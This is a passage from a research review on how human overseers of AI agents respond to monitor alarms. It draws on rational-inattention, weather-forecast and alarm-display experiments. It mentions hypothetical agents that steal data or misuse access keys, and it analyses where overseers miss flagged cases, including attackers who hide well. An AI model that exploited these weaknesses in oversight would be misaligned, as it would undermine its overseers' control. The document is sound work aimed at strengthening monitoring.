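Participants responded to rewards much less than mutual information predicts. With λ calculated from their average accuracy of 67% at the lowest reward, the formula predicts more than 99% accuracy at the next reward level, but they reached only 71%. Pooling people with different costs can itself make the average response slow, but Dean and Neligh also compared reward levels within individuals. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly for the theory in 66 of 221 comparisons and too fast in 8. This casts doubt on the claim that doubling *L* would cut the dismissal cutoff from 2.0% to 0.1%. Telling overseers that a missed attack would be twice as bad as they thought will probably make them look more often,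 but less so than the formula implies.

A second experiment came closer to the overseer's problem because it varied how common each answer was. The 54 participants could earn $10 for correctly judging whether a screen showed 47 or 53 red balls, and they knew in advance how likely each number was. When the two were equally likely, participants missed 29% of the screens with 53 red balls. When only 15% of screens had 53, they missed 51% of those screens, although the screens were no harder to judge. Their overall accuracy was then about 85%, which they could have matched by giving the more common answer every time without looking.

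Dean and Neligh tested the cutoff in the same experiment, using each person's choices at even odds to predict when that person should stop looking and always give the more common answer. Between 27% and 35% of those who should have stopped did so, depending on the odds, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking. So the cutoff predicts who is more likely to stop looking, but most people beyond it still sometimes chose the rarer answer. Real overseers would probably not ignore alarms that are right only 1.8% of the time as completely as the table suggests. But the rarest case in this experiment came up in 15% of screens, more than eight times that rate, so these data don't show what people do at 2%.

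Dean and Neligh ruled out the idea that people have a fixed, noisy perception and simply make the best of it. Their 28 participants answered two sets of questions in random order. In one set, they chose between a safe payment and a second option that was slightly better in one case and worse in the other. They had little reason to find out which case it was, and they picked the second option in 28% of the cases where it was better. The other set added a third option, which paid a lot in one case and nothing in the other. This made it worth finding out which case it was, and people who found out also picked the second option when it was right, so its share rose to 56%. If perception were fixed, adding a third option could not have made people pick the second one more often. An overseer who gets a new and more consequential button, such as one that revokes an agent's access, might likewise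 begin to read the records more carefully.

The last of the four experiments (23 participants) exposed another fault in the mutual-information measure. Participants had to say whether a screen had more than 50 red balls, and the true number ranged from 41 to 60. Since the payoff was the same for 51 as for 60, mutual information predicts equally many mistakes for both. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each extra ball of distance from 50. In monitoring, likewise, two alarms with the same probability and stakes may need very different amounts of reading, and an attacker who hides well makes λ larger for the cases that the overseer most needs to catch.

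The measure did better where the possible cases had no natural order. In a 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh described a letter-recognition task for which the measure's prediction was roughly right. In *Attention and Choices with Multiple States and Actions*, Civelli, Deck and Tutino asked people to pick the top-ranked of four possibilities and found moderate support for the measure. Even when the first- and second-ranked possibilities paid the same, participants chose the first too often.

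### Fixed and elastic attention

If an overseer's capacity for attention is fixed, as in Sims's model, a better monitor format can only move attention from one alarm to another. If capacity is elastic, as in Matějka and McKay's model, the format can also change how much attention the overseer gives in total.

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) devised a test of whether people have a fixed capacity and applied it to existing experiments. If they do, they should be equally accurate at every reward when only the reward for a correct answer changes. But accuracy varied with the reward in Dean and Neligh's ball task, in a task that involved counting about 40 dots, and in one where people judged whether a display had more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. In the shapes task, accuracy rose from 63% to 68% as the reward grew 32-fold.

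In two tasks, however, higher rewards made almost no difference. In one, from the version of Dean and Neligh's work published in 2023, 55 people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. Accuracy was about 83% at the lowest reward and 84% at a reward 19 times as high, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, 81 people judged the size of an angle. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort is of little use in this task because staring at an angle for longer doesn't reveal its size.

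Some of an overseer's cases are like counting dots, where more effort helps. If the record shows which key the agent used and whose it was, an overseer who reads for longer will find out. Other cases are like judging an angle. If nothing in the record settles whether the agent meant to steal data, higher stakes and sterner instructions won't help, but better evidence might.

### Overconfidence and clutter

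Rationally inattentive people know how much they don't know. Overprecise people believe that their estimates are more accurate than they are, so they see less point in looking. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, add this bias to the standard theory. The best weight to put on new evidence, as opposed to one's earlier belief, becomes

*v*/(*v* + *n*) − λ/(2*φv*),

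where *v* is how uncertain people think they are (the variance of their earlier belief), *n* is the noise in the evidence, λ is again the cost of attention and *φ* is the reward for accuracy. Overprecision makes *v* too small, which lowers the first term and enlarges the one subtracted from it. A higher reward shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first alone. An overseer who is too sure that the alarms are false would therefore go on underusing the evidence even when the stakes were high.

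The researchers tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 1,200 people in Germany. Participants guessed the average age of people in a group photograph and said how far off they expected to be. They were usually too optimistic. For a picture of physicists at the 1927 Solvay Conference, they expected to miss by about 5 years and missed by 11. After five pictures, two-thirds of them learned whether their guesses had been closer or further off than they expected. Participants then guessed the average age in five new pictures and could revise each guess after seeing the ages of 15 people in the picture. For half of the participants, 85 irrelevant words such as "table" and "spaghetti" surrounded the ages.

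Without feedback or irrelevant words, people gave the new evidence a weight of about 0.60. Hearing that they had been overprecise raised the weight by 0.065, and irrelevant words lowered it by 0.14. The model also predicts that irrelevant words have a larger effect on overprecise people, but the preregistered analysis showed no sign of this. A more detailed analysis did, but the researchers devised it after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence.

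Most experiments on costly attention vary the reward, the odds or the difficulty of the task. The experiment with irrelevant words is unusual because it changed the presentation and kept the evidence the same. The ages were identical and stayed in the same positions on the screen. When the words were added, the typical participant looked at the ages for a little over a second longer, yet people used them less and made larger errors. A monitor that surrounds its probability with a page of generated commentary could have the same effect. But commentary about the case is more relevant than the words in the experiment, and the participants were working for a 5% chance of being eligible for a €10 bonus. Overseers with more at stake might make the effort to find the number.

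### Which errors a machine's advice can increase

Boyacı and colleagues use rational inattention to model how a person with limited attention uses machine advice that takes no effort to process. The person must answer yes or no to each case and gains 1 for a correct answer. In the basic version, the machine checks one aspect of the case perfectly. A negative result proves the answer is no. If the result is positive, yes becomes more likely, and the person decides how closely to examine the rest of the case.

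The paper proves that such advice never lowers accuracy, and that it never leaves the person worse off after subtracting the cost of attention. But it can increase false positives, and it can also make the person work harder. Suppose that 30% of cases are true problems and that the machine clears 40% of all cases as harmless. Half of the remaining cases are then true problems. The paper's formulas give these results for two people, one of whom finds attention twice as costly as the other:

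| | λ = 0.5, alone | λ = 0.5, with machine | λ = 1, alone | λ = 1, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed problems (% of all cases) | 9.1 | 3.6 | 25.1 | 8.1 |
| False positives (% of all cases) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Total errors (% of all cases) | 11.9 | 7.2 | 26.9 | 16.1 |
| Cost of attention per case | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The second person, working alone, says no to nearly everything after barely looking, which produces few false positives but many misses. Once the machine has removed the clearly harmless cases, the rest are as likely to be harmful as harmless and are worth some thought, so the person puts in more than twice as much effort, says yes more often and is sometimes wrong. The first person was already looking hard and can relax a little. A company that introduced a monitor to save its most overloaded overseers some work might therefore find them working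 harder and stopping more harmless agents, and could wrongly conclude that the monitor had failed.

Dividing the alarms into three groups had a similar effect. The overseer went from taking no actions to taking about eight against harmless sessions and about twelve against serious ones.

Misses can also increase if the machine sometimes clears true problems. In an extension of the model, this happens when true problems are so common that a person working alone would have judged almost every case a problem. Few monitoring queues are like that, but an earlier filter could create one. If overseers see only the 80% group, and a second tool marks some of those cases as probably fine, they may dismiss a few true problems they would otherwise have stopped.

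This is a mathematical model with no human participants. It assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable the machine is and uses Bayes' rule to combine its advice with the other evidence.

### When withholding detail helps

A designer who wants overseers to miss as little as possible might not mind how hard they have to work. Elliot Lipnowski, Laurent Mathevet and Dong Wei studied this conflict in *Attention Management* (2020). In their model, an adviser wants the listener to make good decisions but, unlike the listener, ignores the effort that attention takes. They proved that revealing everything is always best for the adviser only if there is a single issue to learn about, such as whether an alarm is true or false. With several issues, withholding some information can be better, because learning about one issue can reduce the listener's reason to study another. For example, if a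 report shows both whether an agent broke a minor logging rule and whether it copied private data, an overseer might settle the easy question and move on. Leaving out the logging rule could then lead the overseer to check more closely whether data was copied.

Alexander Bloedel and Ilya Segal (2018) study a related problem in which the listener has to spend attention on the message, and so may take in only part of even a perfectly informative one. This is closer to a monitor whose report takes time to read, while the advice in Boyacı and colleagues' model, which takes no attention to absorb, is closer to a number or a colour that the overseer sees at a glance.

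A coarser report can help even with a single issue if an examination takes a fixed amount of work. Suppose that 100 alarms include 10 true problems, and that overseers think a case is worth examining only if its probability is above 7%. If they know only that the average alarm has a 10% chance of being true, they examine all 100 and find all 10 problems. If the monitor instead divides the alarms into 20 at 30% and 80 at 5%, they examine only the first group, finding 6 problems and missing 4. The overseers consider the 80 examinations they avoid worth the 4 misses. But if the company thinks a miss is as bad as 50 examinations, the 4 misses are as bad as 200 examinations, which outweighs the 80 saved.

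Hiding the groups is a risky way to fix this. It works here because the alarms' average probability is above the overseers' threshold. With the 1,018 alarms, whose average is 1.8%, the same overseers would examine none of them. The company could instead show the probabilities and require overseers to examine every case above 2%, which in the smaller example means all 100.

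## How people understand and use the chance of rain

A probability helps overseers only if they roughly understand what it refers to and act on it sensibly. Weather forecasts are a good test of both, because American media have reported the chance of rain since 1965 and researchers have studied what people think it means and how they use it.

### What a 30% chance of rain means

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities to imagine a forecast with a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Participants chose the most and least appropriate of three readings:

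- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region;
- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Forecasters who give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow mean that when weather conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

| City | People | Chance of rain in the mass media | Most common reading |
|---|---|---|---|
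| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Share of days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Share of time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Share of time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Share of time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Share of time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the share of days, the correct reading, compared with a fifth to a third of people in the European cities. In all four European cities, people most often picked it as the least appropriate reading. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose correctly (a correlation of 0.2), and people in Amsterdam did poorly after 27 years of them. When explaining the forecast in their own words, some people said that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain, and others thought the number described how much rain would fall.

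How many people seem to misunderstand a chance of rain depends on how researchers ask. In *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, Peachey, Schultz and colleagues asked 92 students to explain a 60% chance of rain in their own words. Few mentioned time or area, and 4% described a share of days. Two-thirds restated the forecast, which doesn't show whether they understood it. *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, Mylne's 2023 review for Britain's Met Office, reports that the psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota consider the "days like tomorrow" answer cumbersome. When they offered people "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" instead, the vast majority chose it. Some of the Europeans who rejected the right answer may therefore have rejected its wording.

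The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues (2009) tested clearer ways to present the forecast in three experiments with more than 450 students, according to the University of Washington. In one, each student saw a chance of rain with a cloud icon, a pie chart or a bar graph, and answered questions about how long and over how much of the area it would rain. Neither could be determined from the forecast, and 43% of students correctly said so for both. In a later experiment, 52% answered both correctly, and errors were significantly less common when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain, as in "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain", which makes it harder to believe that rain is certain.

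Pictures gave mixed results. Mylne reports some improvement when a pie chart accompanied the number, but Peachey and colleagues note that a pie chart a quarter full of raindrops led some people to think it would rain over a quarter of the area or for a quarter of the time. A picture of a proportion can be ambiguous in the same way as the number, because it doesn't show what the whole represents.

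### The missing reference class

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame these misreadings on a missing reference class, the set of cases that a probability refers to. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, meaning that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Both sides understood percentages but had different reference classes in mind, which the psychiatrist discovered only after changing the wording.

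An AI monitor that reports a session as "70% suspicious" invites similar confusion. The readings below are an inference from the weather surveys, which didn't include people who oversee AI:

| What an overseer might take "70% suspicious" to mean | Similar reading of a rain forecast | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the session looks wrong | Share of time or area | The overseer expects a long stretch of misconduct and overlooks one harmful command |
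| The problem is 70% as bad as it could be | Amount of rain | A likely but trivial problem gets urgent treatment |
| The monitor is 70% confident in its own judgement | Share of meteorologists who expect rain | The overseer trusts an opinion that nobody has checked against outcomes |
| 70% of similar sessions proved to be true problems | Share of days | The overseer weighs the case correctly, if the monitor is calibrated |

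Even the last reading is incomplete without a definition of "similar". Suppose 6% of past sessions with a score near 83 were serious, but the figure was 15% among those in which the agent also used another team's access key. Both percentages could be correct for the same session. The second is more specific but is based on fewer cases, and an overseer who sees only a percentage can't tell which group of sessions it comes from.

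Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain that rain follows 3 in 10 such predictions, and that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. A monitor's report could state that about 6 in 100 past sessions with similar scores involved a serious problem and 94 did not, and describe the likely harm separately. That takes longer to read than "6%", so a company might explain what the percentage means in training and in a note beside the list instead of repeating it for every case.

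### Salting the roads

Surveys of how people define the chance of rain don't show whether they make good decisions with it. LeClerc tested this with a game in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), a dissertation that Joslyn supervised. Students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if it froze. The best players earned a few real dollars. By the cost-loss rule, students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

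Everyone saw a temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else, while others also saw a percentage ("20% chance" of freezing), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or advice to salt or not. The advice was a verdict with the threshold in exactly the right place, so anyone who followed it every night would have made the best possible decisions. LeClerc doubled the size of the forecast errors for half of the nights. The table shows how much worse than the best possible decisions each group's choices were, on average, per night:

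| Forecast | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| With advice | $127 | $459 |
| With a percentage | $91 | $355 |
| With a frequency | $89 | $320 |

Across both kinds of night, the groups given percentages or frequencies did significantly better than the group given only a temperature, but the group given advice did not. These results come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference, and their trust stayed lower even after the forecasts improved.

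The probabilities helped students judge which nights were worth salting. Those with percentages or frequencies salted on 77% of the nights when it was worthwhile and 16% of the nights when it wasn't, compared with 70% and 26% for the others. But their decisions were still poor. Someone who ignored every forecast and salted every night would have ended only $76 short of the best possible result with the more accurate forecasts, and would have made the best possible choices with the less accurate ones. Few students worked out the ratio of cost to loss. Those with percentages who described a threshold for salting put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the right level. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students with percentages left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature.

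In a second experiment with 164 students, LeClerc showed some of them the calculation behind the advice and told others that following it would benefit them in the long run even if it was sometimes wrong. Neither explanation significantly improved the students' trust in the advice or the expected value of their decisions.

In a third experiment, people given both advice and a probability did better than people given only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best. But nobody in that experiment saw a probability without advice, so the probability alone could account for the gain.

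*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) did include every combination. In it, 240 students played 100 rounds of a similar game, in which avoiding a possible loss of 100 tokens cost either 25 or 75. Students given recommendations were better at sticking to the choice that would have been best without a forecast, while those given probabilities were better at departing from it. Giving students both captured most of the two gains.

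Overseers who know that almost all alarms are false usually dismiss them, and Bolton and Katok's result may be weaker evidence than it seems that probabilities would change that. In their game, people needed to depart from their usual choice only when the probability was above 75% or below 25%, depending on the cost, and the intuitive response to those numbers was the right one. An overseer who should examine anything above 2% has to act on probabilities that seem low enough to ignore.

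### How much false alarms mattered

LeClerc suspected that people had ignored the advice because it was so often wrong. In the more accurate half of the first game, the advice was to salt on 42 of 60 nights, and it didn't freeze on 25 of those 42. On average, people stopped following the advice after only three nights. Roulston and Smith had suggested that a higher warning threshold could get people to follow the advice again, and LeClerc tested this in an experiment later published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015).

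The analysis covered 354 students, who played for 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%, but different groups received advice based on thresholds from 10% to 40%. Half of those with advice also saw the probability of freezing. The expected cost in the table is what students' decisions would cost per night on average, leaving out luck:

| Advised to salt at | Nights with a warning | Share of warnings that were false | Freezing nights without a warning (of 18) | Expected cost, advice only | Expected cost, advice and probability |
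|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

(The share of false warnings is one minus the positive predictive value, though LeClerc calls it the false-alarm rate.)

The cry-wolf effect was moderate. Across both formats, the decisions of people who received advice at the 10% threshold cost $44 a night more than those of people who received it at 30%, or about 0.6 standard deviations. They also trusted the advice less (2.3 versus 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6). Lost trust doesn't explain all of the extra cost, because salting at a 10% chance of freezing was bad advice. Compliance is a better measure of the effect, and it was highest at the two middle thresholds. At 40%, people trusted the advice at least as much but followed it less, perhaps because it had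 missed most of the freezing nights.

Raising the threshold from the correct 20% to 30% saved people who saw only the advice $16 a night, which could be due to chance, and did not significantly change their trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59 a night and made people significantly more likely to follow the advice. A company whose overseers have begun to ignore alarms might therefore benefit more from showing the probability behind each alarm than from flagging fewer cases. But between 53% and 68% of the warnings in this experiment were false, a narrow range and far below the 98% in the example of the 1,018 alarms. False alarms could have a much larger effect at that rate.

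### When a low probability calls for action

The most worrying result for AI monitoring comes from another version of the game, with 286 students in the analysis. On one night, the temperature might fall to 0°F (−18°C) or below. Protecting the roads in such cold required a special treatment that cost $2,000, and the penalty for going without it was $12,000, so the threshold for treating the roads was again 17%. Some students saw only the forecast temperature, and others also saw the probability of such cold. A third group saw a comparison with a normal winter night, for example that the odds of such cold were 9.5 times greater than usual.

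| Probability of extreme cold | Was the treatment worthwhile? | Used it, temperature only | Used it, with probability | Used it, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes, barely | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 24%, fewer than a fifth of the students who saw the probability took the precaution, compared with three-quarters of those who saw only the temperature. This was probably because a forecast of 3°F looked dangerously close to zero, while a 24% chance looked small. On the other nights, when the decision was about ordinary frost, the students who saw probabilities again did best.

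Each student faced only one such night, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned from a mistake. But most cases an AI monitor reports will have low probabilities. An overseer may see "6%" and move on, even though the possible loss is large enough to make the case worth examining.

Comparisons with the base rate have the opposite fault, because they can make a small risk sound alarming. Flagged sessions in the earlier example are almost 90 times as likely to be serious as random ones, but the average flagged session isn't worth examining. Overseers who saw such a comparison with every alarm might want to examine them all. A monitor could instead show the probability next to the threshold for action, such as "6% (examine above 2%)". This resembles the combination of advice and probability that did well in the salting game, though LeClerc didn't test this wording or probabilities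 this low.

### Numbers and words

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, concludes that average people can make sense of probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if forecasters present them appropriately. According to Mylne's summary, the review identified 327 relevant studies, and nearly all of those that compared probabilities with definite forecasts found better decisions, more trust or better understanding with probabilities. This supports giving probabilities rather than a bare prediction such as "35°F tonight". It is weaker evidence against giving a verdict, because a good verdict already takes into account what the user stands to lose by acting or not acting, and a temperature doesn't.

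Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number beside any verbal description of likelihood, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance)". People comfortable with numbers tend to rely on the number, and others rely more on the words. Words alone are risky because their meaning changes with the event. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take the same phrase to mean 10–15% for a hurricane. An overseer could similarly read "possible data theft" as more likely than "possible logging error", even if the monitor assigned both the same probability.

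The evidence is mixed on whether percentages or frequencies work better, and students in LeClerc's study did about equally well with either. In a study by Peachey and colleagues, 90% of students liked "chance of rain tomorrow is 20%", while 33% liked "a 1 in 5 chance".

Two British studies that Mylne describes bear more directly on graded alerts. In the Weather Game, an online experiment, more than 8,000 players decided when and where to sell ice cream. They did better with a numerical chance of rain than with a symbol or a high, medium or low rating, and adding a bar to the number made no difference. The other study used the Met Office's severe weather warnings, whose colours combine how likely the weather is with how much damage it would do. People made better decisions when they saw the likelihood and impact as well as the colour, though they still gave the colour more weight. Overseers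 may therefore respond mainly to the colour if a monitor displays a red label beside a 6% probability.

An alert's history can also change how people read it. Ripberger and colleagues report that people worry more about a moderate risk when it has been upgraded from low than when it has been downgraded from high. If a monitor revises its probability while an agent is still working, overseers could likewise worry more about a session that has risen from 2% to 10% than about one that has fallen from 40% to 10%.

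Research on risk communication beyond weather has gaps too. In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig (2025) reviewed earlier reviews and found that most were about health and that they leaned towards North American and European studies.

### Good decisions from a wrong definition

People can misunderstand what a chance of rain means and still use it well, because many decisions require only that a higher number means a stronger reason to act. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average was 56% for people who read the forecast as a share of days, 54% for share of time and 51% for share of area. Someone who wrongly thinks that 70% means rain for most of the day is still right to take an umbrella more readily than at 30%. In the salting game, players didn't have to define a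 probability, and they could learn from each night's outcome how often it froze at a given forecast probability.

People also choose the probability at which they act according to what is at stake. Most of Peachey and colleagues' students would prepare to protect elderly people from extreme heat at a probability between 10% and 50%, whereas the most common threshold for moving a picnic indoors was 60%. Professionals differ even when they face the same hazard, so a single warning threshold couldn't suit them all. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) report in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* that about 30% of German emergency managers would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50%, and about 35% at 70%.

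Misunderstanding a probability causes more trouble when the decision depends on a low cutoff. People who think that 10% means rain for a tenth of the day expect certain rain, and Joslyn's students who made such errors were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hood. With a monitor, the effect would depend on the misreading. An overseer who thought "6%" meant that 6% of the session was harmful would be right to open the case, but for the wrong reason. One who took it for a low severity rating would dismiss the case. Both could still put cases in the intended order, so a misunderstood probability may be useful for ranking even when it is useless for deciding when to stop reviewing.

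### Learning from the outcome

Weather is unusually easy to learn from. A person who leaves the umbrella at home still finds out whether it rained, and LeClerc's players saw the temperature every morning whether or not they had salted the roads. Rain and frost are also easy to recognise, while people may disagree about whether an agent's odd behaviour was a serious problem.

An overseer who dismisses a case usually learns nothing more about it, and overseers learn slowly even from the cases they open. If they examine ten sessions that each have a 6% probability of being harmful, there is a 54% chance that all ten will be harmless, and they may decide that "6%" means never. LeClerc cites experiments in which people who learned about a risk from experience thought it less likely than people who read a description of it. Overseers who see the same low percentages every day and rarely find harm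 might also come to underestimate the risk, even if they understood the numbers at first.

The weather experiments also presented one forecast at a time, and players could salt on any night they chose. They never had to skip one night in order to salt on another, so the results provide little evidence about whether overseers with 1,018 alarms and time to examine 100 would do better with probabilities or a ranked list.

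A company could improve its overseers' feedback by having someone examine a random sample of dismissed cases and report the results. This would be slow for rare problems. A sample of 100 from the 958 least suspicious alarms in the earlier example would take more than eight hours to examine and contain an average of 0.5 serious sessions.

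## Laboratory comparisons of two-level and graded alarms

Players in the salting game had nothing else to do, so they could give each forecast their full attention, but overseers rarely can. Since the 1980s, alarm researchers have studied this problem by giving people a second task, so that dealing with each alarm takes time from other work. Several of these experiments compared a two-level alarm, which gives a verdict, with a graded alert, which divides the same alarms into levels.

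### The dual-task experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a simulated chemical plant at the Technische Universität Berlin. In one part of the screen, participants have 15 seconds to work out how much of a chemical to order by subtracting one number from another. In another part, a container of finished product arrives every six to ten seconds. An automatic system shows a green light if the product seems acceptable and a red light if it doesn't. Participants can click a button to repair the container or let it pass. In some versions they can first open the raw data, which show for certain whether the container is faulty, but this takes time away from the orders.

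Participants practise with the alarm beforehand and hear a sound after each mistake, so they learn how often the alarm is right. In most of the experiments, the researchers then tell them the exact figures. During the test, they get no feedback.

Participants typically earned 1.5 points for a correct order and lost 2 for repairing a good container or passing a faulty one. When the two errors are equally bad, people who can't check an alarm should respond to every alarm if more than half are true, and to none if fewer than half are. An overseer of AI agents could have a threshold of 2% instead of 50%, so a habit that is harmless in the simulated plant, such as ignoring alarms that are mostly false, could do serious harm in monitoring.

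### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to trust a warning less, and respond to it less, after earlier false alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an early experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995). Participants usually responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

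Some people respond to some alarms and ignore others. Psychologists call this probability matching when the share they respond to is close to the share that are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded at roughly these rates, and about a tenth responded to all the alarms or to none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms makes little sense for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 30% of them, 58% of the decisions will be right, compared with 70% if the person ignored every alarm. If missing a true alarm were much worse than responding to a false one, responding to every alarm would be better than either.

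Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarm reliability, with between 10% and 90% of alarms true, on 56 students who couldn't check the raw data. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of true alarms by changing how many containers were faulty. By the second half of the test, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were.

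The averages resembled matching but combined students who behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 3 responded to nearly all, and the other 16 fell in between. Those in this last group tended to respond more often than matching would predict, for example to 66% of alarms when half were true. Similarly, a company whose overseers open half of their alarms on average might have some who open nearly all of them and others who open almost none.

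Overseers who used matching in the earlier example, where 1.8% of the 1,018 daily alarms are true, would miss about 98% of the true alarms. If they opened 1.8% of the alarms at random, they would examine 18 sessions a day and find a serious one about every three days.

### Three levels against two

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a graded alarm that they called a likelihood alarm display. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers indicated a problem. A colour or a synthetic voice told them how likely a problem was. The researchers concluded that such displays could help people divide their attention and didn't necessarily add to their workload. But only four people took part, and the graded alarm was better than a two-level one only when the workload was high.

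*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) reports a larger experiment, in which 40 students using a simple flight simulator kept the aircraft level, managed its fuel and dealt with engine alarms. Their scores measured how well they distinguished true alarms from false ones, with 0.5 meaning not at all. When the probability of a malfunction was 10%, students scored 0.51 with a two-level alarm and 0.77 with a graded one. When it was 90%, both groups scored 0.50, because they responded to practically every alarm. This suggests that grading is most useful when true problems are uncommon, although they are far rarer in AI monitoring than the 10% tested here.

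The Berlin plant provided a more detailed comparison. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, randomly assigned 60 people to a two-level or a three-level alarm, with or without the option of checking the raw data. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Both systems flagged the same 68 containers, but the three-level system divided them into 16 red alarms ("too high") and 52 amber warnings ("possibly too high"):

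| What the participant saw | Share that were true | Responded, when checking was impossible | Responded at once, when checking was possible | Checked first, when checking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level system: alarm | 43% | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Three-level system: warning | 29% | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Three-level system: alarm | 88% | 99% | 63% | 37% |

People trusted the three-level system more and completed more orders with it, whether or not they could check. When they couldn't check, they also made fewer wrong decisions about the containers. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that a false warning damages trust less than a false alarm, because a message that something is "possibly" wrong isn't disproved when nothing turns out to be wrong.

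The response rates imply that nearly all of the errors avoided were unnecessary repairs. People who can't check alerts can't tell true ones from false ones within a level, so at these rates users of the two-level alarm would make about 26 unnecessary repairs and ignore about 10 true alerts per 100 containers. Users of the three-level alarm would make about 13 unnecessary repairs but still ignore about 10 true alerts, almost all of them amber. More than half of the faults the system detected triggered amber alerts, and people ignored most amber alerts.

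For an AI company, the three-level alarm would therefore save work and lead to fewer interventions against agents that had done nothing wrong, but it might not catch more of the agents that had. Participants had little reason to mind this, since a miss was no worse for them than an unnecessary repair. Overseers who considered a miss 50 times as bad might treat amber warnings differently, but none of the Berlin experiments tested this.

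### Four levels, or a higher threshold

If three levels are better than two, four might be better still. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, 44 students used alarms with two, three or four levels (counting the green light as one) and couldn't check the raw data. Each system again flagged 68 of 100 containers:

| System | Message | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Average number responded to |
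|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Lower warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| | Higher warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with two, and fewer again with four. The graded alarms significantly reduced unnecessary repairs but not misses. Unlike in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, they made no difference to the number of orders completed.

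Users of the four-level system responded to most of the higher warnings and almost none of the lower ones. They may have reduced the four levels to two, treating a lower warning as a green light and everything above it as an alarm. If so, a two-level alarm with a higher threshold could have served the same purpose.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* by adding a stricter alarm to the other three, and analysed data from 59 students. The stricter alarm sounded only where the four-level system would have given a higher warning or an alarm, so 69% of its alarms were true. It did better than all the others. Its users responded to every alarm and missed the fewest faults, even though it failed to flag about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about 1 for the more sensitive alarms. Users of the sensitive two-level alarm ignored enough true alarms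 to miss more faults overall than users of the stricter one.

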